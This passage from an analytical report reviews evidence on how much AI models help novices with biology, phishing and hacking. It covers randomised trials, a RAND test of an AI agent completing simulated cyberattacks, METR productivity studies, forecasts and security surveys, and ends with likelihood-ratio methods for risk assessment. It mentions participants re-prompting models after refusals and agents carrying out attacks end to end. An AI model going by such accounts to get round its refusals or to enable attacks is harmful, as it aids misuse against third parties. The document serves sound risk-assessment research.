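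Later models did better. In a comparison by AISI, non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure as non-experts with only the internet. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the success rate with models would be 34%, and if 50% had, it would be 82%.

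*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of work done at a computer. Its 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those allowed to use AI could combine several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The summary of results describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is also an odds ratio, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

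Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. The AI group also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the eighth set, a virology design problem, the scores were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. All participants had received the key scientific paper for that problem, so AI couldn't help by finding it. An attacker who already has the right document may gain less from a chatbot than one who doesn't know where to look.

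The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and the other 47 were randomly assigned to work with or without it, typically on one programming task each. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, although some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On a written test, a participant can succeed by copying a model's answer, so the results partly measure how willing novices were to trust the model. Copying is real uplift when the crime consists of writing something, such as a phishing email or malware, but the test results are much weaker evidence about crimes that require hands-on skill.

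Developers have acted on less evidence than this. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's planning trials found notable uplift for Claude Opus 4, which contributed to the company's decision to release it under stricter safeguards. They say earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company can reasonably take precautions on such grounds, but a risk assessment shouldn't report a failure to rule out uplift as a finding of uplift.

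### Phishing experiments

Phishing is unusually easy to test, because researchers can send different emails to randomly chosen people and count who clicks. These experiments come closest to measuring the probability that an attempt succeeds. They don't measure how many emails a criminal would send, and they often leave out the filters that would stop some of them.

The first results favoured human writers. In 2023 IBM sent phishing emails to staff at a healthcare company, and 14% clicked on the version its specialists had written, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's version. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, but the AI version took about five minutes to produce and the human one about 16 hours.

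By late 2024, AI could write phishing emails that were as effective as those written by human experts. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups, each sent a different kind of email. In the group sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written without help. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

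Whether this result shows uplift depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. AI raises the success rate by 42 percentage points for a fraudster who would otherwise have sent the generic email. It doesn't raise the rate for one who could already write like an expert, but it saves many hours, which could still increase total harm if the fraudster spends them on more victims. The experiment also had only about 25 people per group, so the margin of error on the gap between the AI and the experts was about 28 points either way, too wide to distinguish equal performance from a fairly large difference.

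In repeated comparisons by the training company Hoxhunt, its AI system was 31% less effective than its human specialists in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. Hoxhunt built the AI system and sells protection against phishing, so it had reasons to want the AI to do better. The direction of its results still agrees with Heiding's result. In a 2025 test by Reuters and Heiding, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on chatbot-written emails, but the test didn't include human-written emails, so it shows only that chatbot-written ones can work.

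### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published test of hands-on biology ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the extra filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

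The participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three tasks together modelled the main steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The people judging their samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one after seeing the data.

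Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

In the secondary results, success was higher with AI in four of the five tasks, though not significantly. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is less reliable because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created.

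Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the comparison group. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it gives reason to suspect a modest benefit but does not demonstrate one.

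Participants' own ratings of AI were lukewarm. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells either. But AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because participants chose how much to use AI. A participant may ask more questions either to continue an experiment that is going well or to fix one that isn't.

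In transcripts from the trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes in a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up first.

### Why a trial can miss a real effect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It depends on the number of participants and on how common success is. When success is rare, even a large trial produces few successes to compare.

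Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, and a trial puts 80 people in each group. On average, four people will succeed without AI and eight with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of four, so the trial would have only about a 23% probability of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold. It would miss a real doubling about three times out of four. The number of people needed for a power of 80% falls steeply as success becomes more common:

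| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 40% | 80% | about 20 |

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% probability of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. The internet group, which worked without AI, had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

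The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots turned most novices into competent virologists. If AI had given novices the 40% success rate that the researchers had planned for, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, and seeing only four would have been practically impossible. The trial doesn't show that chatbots made no difference, and for a harm as severe as a biological attack, doubling a small probability could matter a great deal.

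Future trials could gain statistical power by choosing tasks that more people can finish, or by scoring progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did afterwards. But an easier task may be less relevant to a real attack, and someone who completes nine steps of a ten-step procedure has still not produced anything dangerous.

### A hacking trial and its sequel

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent in cybersecurity, a trial that RAND carried out for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from first access to final goal. Half of them had access to AI chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

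The effects of AI on completing a whole attack were mostly not significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks provide very little evidence about uplift. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI helping them get started. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference wasn't significant either, and it compares only the people who succeeded.

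Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants needed at least three further attempts. The trial therefore measured the uplift the public could get from these products, which may be lower than the uplift from the same models without safeguards.

Four weeks after these results were published in May 2026, RAND showed that they were already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which can run commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants using 2025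 chatbots had failed at the harder challenges after eight hours.

The second study had no novices and no comparison group, so by itself it only tests a model. The first trial provides a baseline, since almost nobody in it completed the harder attacks without AI. Nearly every novice who could install and start the agent would therefore count as uplift. If only half could do that, the completion rate would still rise by about 50 percentage points. Between the two studies, the models got stronger and an agent replaced the chat window. Comparing them can't show which change mattered more, but an attacker gets both.

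Sperisen and colleagues caution that in one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which would make the task look easier than it was. Also, nobody was watching the targets for intruders or shutting them out. Uplift could be much smaller against a company with a competent security team, but close to the simulated result against a small firm that hasn't patched its systems for months.

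A null result from mid-2025 is therefore a poor guide to hacking in late 2026. It is harder to say how outdated the laboratory result is. An agent can carry out a computer attack from beginning to end, so a better model can completely replace the novice's missing skill, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand. Better models could correct the mistakes in analysing sequences that held back the AI group, but they may help less with the physical skills that participants preferred to learn from videos. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's ability to use them will improve.

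## How perceptions of AI compare with measurements

Researchers who run trials to measure AI's effects rarely ask participants to estimate those effects. A few studies have collected both measurements and participants' estimates, or have compared people's forecasts with later results. None tests security staff on misuse uplift. In the most direct comparison, software developers estimated how much AI had sped up their own work.

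### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

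Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading tools in the first half of 2025.

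| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning specialists, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| Measurement | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

After the study, the developers estimated that AI had reduced the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%, so they were wrong by 39 percentage points. Even if the real slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, they were wrong by 22 points.

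The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the developers' own reports of how long each task had taken. The developers could say how long they had worked, but not how long the same work would have taken under the other condition.

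Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could be why it felt faster, though the evidence for that explanation is mixed. Beforehand, they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after weeks of experience they still believed it had saved them 20%.

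The slowdown may be peculiar to this setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which made it harder for AI to help. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, estimated that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval, so a belief that AI saved 20% would have been about right there. METR's trial therefore shows that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them, but not that they always overrate AI.

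### Newer tools and a harder experiment

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR still thinks that developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates are too low.

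The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

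Held-back tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose that AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks a developer submits and 90% on the ones the developer keeps back, as in the two-hour example. If the held-back tasks would make up a tenth of the developer's working time without AI, the overall saving is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90% ≈ 13%

which is about three times what the trial would find. There were other problems too. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and couldn't say how long either had taken.

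Refusing paid work is a stronger signal than answering a survey, and these developers may have been responding to a real benefit that the trial could no longer measure. But their enthusiasm doesn't prove there was one, since developers in the first trial also tended to keep using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

In the spring of 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics (METR, 2026). Their median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast. That would mean AI cut their working time by two-thirds, far more than either estimate from the second trial. The survey and the trial aren't directly comparable, because the survey covered different people and newer tools, and only about 2% of those METR emailed replied.

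Respondents may also have counted work they would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but adds little to the project. When asked about the value of their work instead of its speed, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Similarly, a fraudster might use AI to produce 50 versions of an email in an hour but take no more money than before.

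The survey's answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for poor quality, but consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

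METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The surveys came later, when the tools were better, so part of the gap may reflect real progress.

### Experts who misjudged AI in biology

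Forecasts about biology were wrong in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated when AI would reach certain abilities. One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, written with the help of 57 virologists.

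Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than they expected. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Taken literally, these answers implied a risk five times the baseline as soon as the o3 result came in. The experts might also have responded by trusting the test less, since a model that answers questions about laboratory problems may be of limited use to someone without basic laboratory skills.

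The institute later asked about that kind of practical help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 people predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. The 77 were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

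| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, even though they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. They predicted a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters did, so their main error was about novices' ability. This comparison is rough because it relies on dividing one median by another, which doesn't give the typical respondent's ratio, and because there were few virologists.

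The trial contradicts the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed. That would have been about 21 people, but only four succeeded. Respondents were less clearly wrong about uplift, because the ratio of 2.3 implied by their forecasts lies within the trial's wide confidence interval. The novices who had AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues lost some faith in it, though they got further on most steps than those without it.

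When 65 of the respondents learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, because the trial tested one group of novices with mid-2025 models and the outbreak risk also depends on skilled attackers and accidents.

### Security staff judging their own organisations

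Researchers have not run a comparable test of security staff's beliefs about attackers. The closest evidence concerns what staff believe about their own defences, which they should know better.

In CrowdStrike's ransomware survey, half of the victims said they had felt "very well prepared" before the attack, but only 22% of those recovered within 24 hours. CrowdStrike calls this a "confidence illusion", but it doesn't report how quickly the less confident victims recovered, which is needed to show one. If 10% of them had recovered within 24 hours, confidence would have been associated with faster recovery, whereas 30% would have meant the opposite. Respondents were also recalling their confidence after they knew how the attack had turned out. In addition, a company can be well prepared without expecting to restore everything in a day.

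The results by sector are more useful because they show that confidence was a poor guide to which sectors would recover quickly. Confidence was highest in the public sector (60%) and manufacturing (58%), where just 12% of the confident victims recovered within 24 hours. In IT and telecoms, only 43% had felt very well prepared, but 28% of those recovered that fast. However, factories and public services may have systems that take longer to restore.

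CrowdStrike's marketing blog post *Ransomware Reality* makes the result less clear by describing the confident group as half of all 1,100 respondents, or 550 people. Half of the victims alone would be about 430 people.

Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen (2026), in *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises*, found what they call a false sense of security. They contacted 693 organisations, most of them chosen at random, and 130 responded. About 71% of those who answered the question felt protected against ransomware at least to some extent, and 70% felt protected against phishing and similar scams. Yet 23% had a security incident in the past year.

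These numbers are compatible, because the incidents could all have happened at organisations that felt unprotected, in which case the confident ones would have been right. The published results don't compare incidents at confident and unconfident organisations, so they can't be used to test this. A better reason to doubt the organisations' confidence is that 37% never carry out security audits of any kind, which leaves them little basis for knowing whether they are safe.

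Perceptions and measurements may also differ on which defences work. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents put staff awareness training among the three most effective defences against AI threats. Cicenaitė and colleagues cite recent research finding that simulated phishing campaigns, a common form of this training, often failed to change behaviour for long and sometimes made things worse. Awareness training covers more than simulated phishing, so the respondents could still be right, but Bromiley doesn't say how they judged what had worked.

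SANS also asked senior leaders and practitioners the same question about their organisation's approach to AI risk. 50% of leaders said it had a formal risk management programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this "a real perception difference" because the wording was identical. But the two groups answered separate surveys and may not work for the same organisations. Only 57 leaders took part, so if the samples were random, the margin of error on the 14-point gap would be nearly 14 points. Organisations whose security chief answers a SANS survey may also be more likely to have a formal programme.

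Bromiley adds that some leaders said their organisation had a formal programme and also that it was still in the early stages of writing its policy. The figures don't prove this, since 50% and 44% add up to less than 100%. CrowdStrike found a similar gap between ranks, with 54% of board members and top executives feeling very well prepared, compared with 46% of mid-level managers. Senior people do seem to give more optimistic answers, but neither survey checked whose answers were accurate. SANS could have done so fairly easily by asking both groups at the same organisations and then asking to see the programme.

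### What carries over to judgements about attackers

The developers in METR's study were better placed to estimate AI's effect than security teams are. They were judging their own work, saw each task through to the end, and knew when they had used AI. Defenders have to judge strangers' methods and often never learn whether they were right, so there is no reason to expect their estimates to be more accurate than the developers' were.

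It is less clear whether defenders err in the same direction as developers. Developers may have overrated AI because it made their work feel easier, but defenders don't feel the attacker's effort. Defenders could still overestimate AI's help to attackers because of news stories and vendors' claims. The British interviewees who thought phishing was growing, while the share of businesses affected stayed flat, may be an example. Defenders could also underestimate AI's help because they won't notice it in the most convincing attacks.

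Readers also can't correct a survey result by subtracting 39 points, because the developers' error was about time, whereas a figure such as Darktrace's 73% is a share of respondents. If all 16 developers had believed that AI saved them a little time, a survey would have reported 100% agreement that AI speeds up programming, even though AI slowed the group down on average.

A larger sample wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because it was widely shared. Developers, economists and machine-learning specialists all expected a speed-up. The economists and machine-learning specialists had no stake in the developers' work, yet their forecasts were further off than the developers'. Agreement among several surveys of security staff is likewise weak confirmation, because respondents who read the same news and vendor reports can easily make the same mistake.

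The studies suggest that the direction of error depends on the question. People overestimated how much AI was helping at the time, both in programming and in the laboratory, but expected a model to take longer to pass a difficult test than it did. Respondents to a security survey are therefore more likely to overestimate AI if asked whether it has already made attacks more successful than if asked when it will be able to carry out a given attack. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of studies, and both overestimates concern tools from the first eight months of 2025.

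Practitioners could still be right before researchers can prove it. The best candidates are the developers who refused to give up AI in late 2025. METR came to share their view that AI was helping, although its data were too weak to show by how much. The original group of developers doesn't deserve the same credit. They believed AI had saved them 20% on work they had already done, and they were wrong, even though the saving later measured for returning developers was close to that, at 18%.

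In January 2024, before Google found the first malware that called a language model while running, 74% of respondents to Darktrace's security survey said AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact. That share has barely changed since, so the answers don't show whether respondents had noticed early signs of a growing threat.

Predictions are easier to check than perceptions when they are specific. In mid-2025, 87% of respondents to a CrowdStrike survey expected deepfakes to become a major way of deceiving victims in future ransomware attacks. The survey gave no date and didn't define "major", so almost any later result could be said to confirm the prediction. None of these studies contains a clear case of security staff recognising that AI was helping attackers before other evidence showed it, but the surveys have rarely included questions specific enough for later evidence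 to prove staff right.

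## How to weigh a survey in a risk assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists surveys as one method of gathering evidence on AI risk. It gives no advice on how much a survey should count compared with a trial or a set of incident records, so each assessor has to decide.

### What regulators, reviewers and developers rely on

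The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

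Signatories gather what the European Commission calls "model-independent information", meaning evidence that isn't about a particular model. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, lay interviews and surveys. The example for surveys is research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, which is more like a public survey about chatbots than a survey of security managers about attackers. A vendor's survey could still enter an assessment through a literature review. Companies may also use surveys to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached.

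The Code sets a much stricter standard for tests of models, including human uplift studies. These need internal validity (sound results within the test), external validity (results that carry over to the real world) and reproducibility. To demonstrate internal validity, the Code suggests measures such as a large enough sample, adequate statistical power and controls for other causes of the result. Surveys have no equivalent standard, so a company could cite Darktrace's 73% without knowing how many people had declined to take part. The Code offers some protection at a later step, when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable and has to add a safety margin for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Nobody has measured how accurate security surveys are about misuse uplift, so a company that relied on one would need a wide margin.

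Bengio and colleagues separate three things that survey questions often combine: whether a kind of attack is increasing, whether attackers have used AI for it, and whether AI contributed to the increase. For phishing and deepfakes, they judged that AI had very likely contributed, because it can clearly do the work and several sources reported attackers using it. Those are good reasons to believe AI contributed, but they don't show how much. Most of the evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues say "rarely allow for confident attribution". Security staff could help establish whether attacks are increasing, but most of them know less about AI's role than the investigators who write those reports.

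Developers base release decisions mainly on tests of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI activated extra safeguards for two models in 2025 as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the models had reached the relevant capability level. Google DeepMind added safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

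Murray and colleagues criticise measuring only a model's abilities, because a developer that does this can't know how much its safeguards reduce harm. To estimate harm, it would also need to know how many attackers there are, how often they attack and how well their targets defend themselves. Security staff can supply some of the information about defences, so surveying them could improve the developer's risk assessment even if their answers about attackers were worthless.

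### The likelihood ratio

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no settled method for combining experiments, incident data and expert judgement. Probability theory does at least provide a consistent way to add one piece of evidence to an existing estimate. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

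likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The assessor multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that AI increased the harm from cybercrime by at least a quarter over the past year ("large uplift"). That is equivalent to odds of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. A new survey then finds that most security staff think AI is making attacks worse. The assessor believes a survey would find such a majority with probability 0.95 if uplift were large, and 0.85 if it were not.

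These numbers are assumptions. The second is high because widespread use of AI by attackers, alarming news stories or a leading question could each produce a majority without large uplift. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12, which raises the odds to about 0.48 and the probability to about 32%.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of large uplift |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
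| One survey with a majority | 1.12 | 32% |
| Five such surveys, fully independent | 1.74 | 43% |
| Five such surveys, partly sharing a bias | 1.21 | 34% |
| Five such surveys, all sharing one bias | 1.12 | 32% |
| One controlled trial with a ratio of 5 | 5 | 68% |

The trial in the last row produced a result that was five times as probable if uplift was large as if it was not. An assessor would need 14 or 15 fully independent surveys to match it. A trial provides little evidence if almost nobody finishes the task with or without AI, as happened with the harder attacks in RAND's hacking trial, because the ratio is then close to 1.

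Multiplying the ratios of five surveys is correct only if the result of one doesn't help to predict the results of the others. If respondents everywhere have read the same vendor reports, and those reports produced the first majority, the other four surveys will find majorities too, whether or not uplift is large. Each of the four then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 32%. In the row with a partly shared bias, once the first survey has found a majority, each later survey is assumed to have a 0.98 probability of finding one if uplift is large and 0.96 if it isn't.

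A survey with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 changes the assessor's estimate by less than three percentage points, whatever the initial probability. The change should be smaller still if whoever made the initial estimate had read last year's surveys, because otherwise the assessor would count part of the evidence twice.

A survey that found no majority would be much more informative. Under the same assumptions, the probability of that result is 0.05 if uplift is large and 0.15 if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of one-third and lowers the estimate from 30% to 12.5%. This helps only if sponsors would publish such a result. If they would drop it, nearly every published survey will show a majority whether or not uplift is large, and the likelihood ratio for a majority finding moves even closer to 1.

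### A procedure for a survey in hand

An assessor can work out a ratio for a real survey in six steps. The example here is CrowdStrike's finding that 84% of respondents saw a rise in phishing or credential theft that they suspected involved AI.

1. Identify the quantity measured. The 84% combines a report about the number of incidents with a guess about AI's part in them. It contains no estimate of harm, and nothing about what would have happened without AI.
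2. Check the sample and the wording. CrowdStrike didn't describe how it recruited its respondents, and they reported ransomware about 11 times as often as a random sample of large British businesses did.
3. Ask how respondents could know. A security team can count phishing reports, but most people can't recognise an AI-written email, and CrowdStrike didn't report what respondents based their suspicions on.
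4. Correct for misclassification. Suppose 90% of organisations with a real AI-related rise would report one. If 60% of the other organisations would also report one, the true share is 80%, but if 80% of them would, it is 40%. Nobody has measured this error rate, so no single corrected figure is worth using.
5. Look for an independent source on the same quantity. The British government's survey, which began soon after CrowdStrike's ended, found no significant change in the share of businesses that had experienced phishing, which is weak evidence against a widespread rise.
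6. Assign a weight. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.2 seems reasonable here, which would move a 30% estimate to 34% at most.

It is best to write down the two probabilities before looking at the result. Someone who has already seen the 84% can easily decide that it is what large uplift would produce, and forget to ask how often the same figure would appear without large uplift.

The assessor should then try other plausible values. If the chance of a majority without large uplift were 0.7 instead of 0.85, one survey would raise a 30% estimate to about 37% instead of 32%. If both results lead to the same decision, the assessor doesn't need to settle which assumption is right. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording such assumptions with the evidence for each. They also recommend revising them at fixed intervals and when something substantial changes, such as the release of a much more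 capable model. For a survey, a wave of news coverage would also be a reason to revise them, because it makes a majority more likely regardless of uplift.

### Suitable and unsuitable uses

Surveys are most reliable on matters that respondents know from their own work or their own minds.

| Purpose | Is a survey enough by itself? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what defenders worry about | Yes, with a sound sample | Repeating the questions |
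| Learning about spending plans | Yes | Accounts that show actual spending |
| Judging preparedness | Partly | Tests of backups and response plans |
| Finding cases to investigate | Yes | Files and logs from the attack |
| Following a trend | Yes, if wording and sample stay the same | An independent series |
| Estimating the prevalence of AI-enabled attacks | No | Measured error rates |
| Estimating misuse uplift | No | A comparison without AI |
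| Deciding whether to release a model | No | Tests of that model |

Surveys are only partly suitable for measuring preparedness because respondents can overrate their own defences. Asking whether their company has restored its data from a backup in the past year will reveal more than asking how well prepared they feel.

Survey answers can also provide one input to a larger calculation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people have been exposed to voice-clone fraud by combining census data on age with survey data on how many people encounter scams. If a country has 10 million people over 65 and a sound survey finds that 20% of them received a scam call last year, about 2 million people in that age group received one. People can report scam calls fairly well, but other evidence would have to show how many of the calls used a cloned voice.

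A survey result needs much less support to serve as a lead for an investigation than as an estimate, because leads could still be valuable if only one in ten proved useful. In the SANS survey, 44% of respondents said they had observed AI-assisted exploitation of software weaknesses. Researchers could contact some of them and ask for the attackers' programs, the kind of evidence Google's analysts relied on in their zero-day case.

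Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction for risk models. Deciding which defence to improve first may require only a rough idea of which threat is larger, whereas enforcing a safety threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper estimate of the risk. A practitioner survey can't provide that upper estimate, because respondents may have missed the most convincing attacks and can't have experienced a model that nobody has released. The level of concern among security staff therefore can't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous.

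### Structured expert elicitation

Risk assessors in other fields also have to rely on opinion when data are scarce, as they can be for volcanoes or melting ice sheets. They often use structured expert elicitation, in which a small group of specialists follow a fixed procedure to give numerical estimates and state how uncertain they are. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, these experts estimate the quantity of interest directly, and some versions of the method include a check of how good their estimates are.

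Cooke's Classical Model includes such a check. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes how it works. Before the real questions, experts answer calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question, an expert usually gives three values that, in the expert's view, the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to 20 questions should therefore fall into the four ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

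The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from a standard test that compares the expected and actual counts. Three hypothetical experts show how quickly the score falls when their ranges are too narrow:

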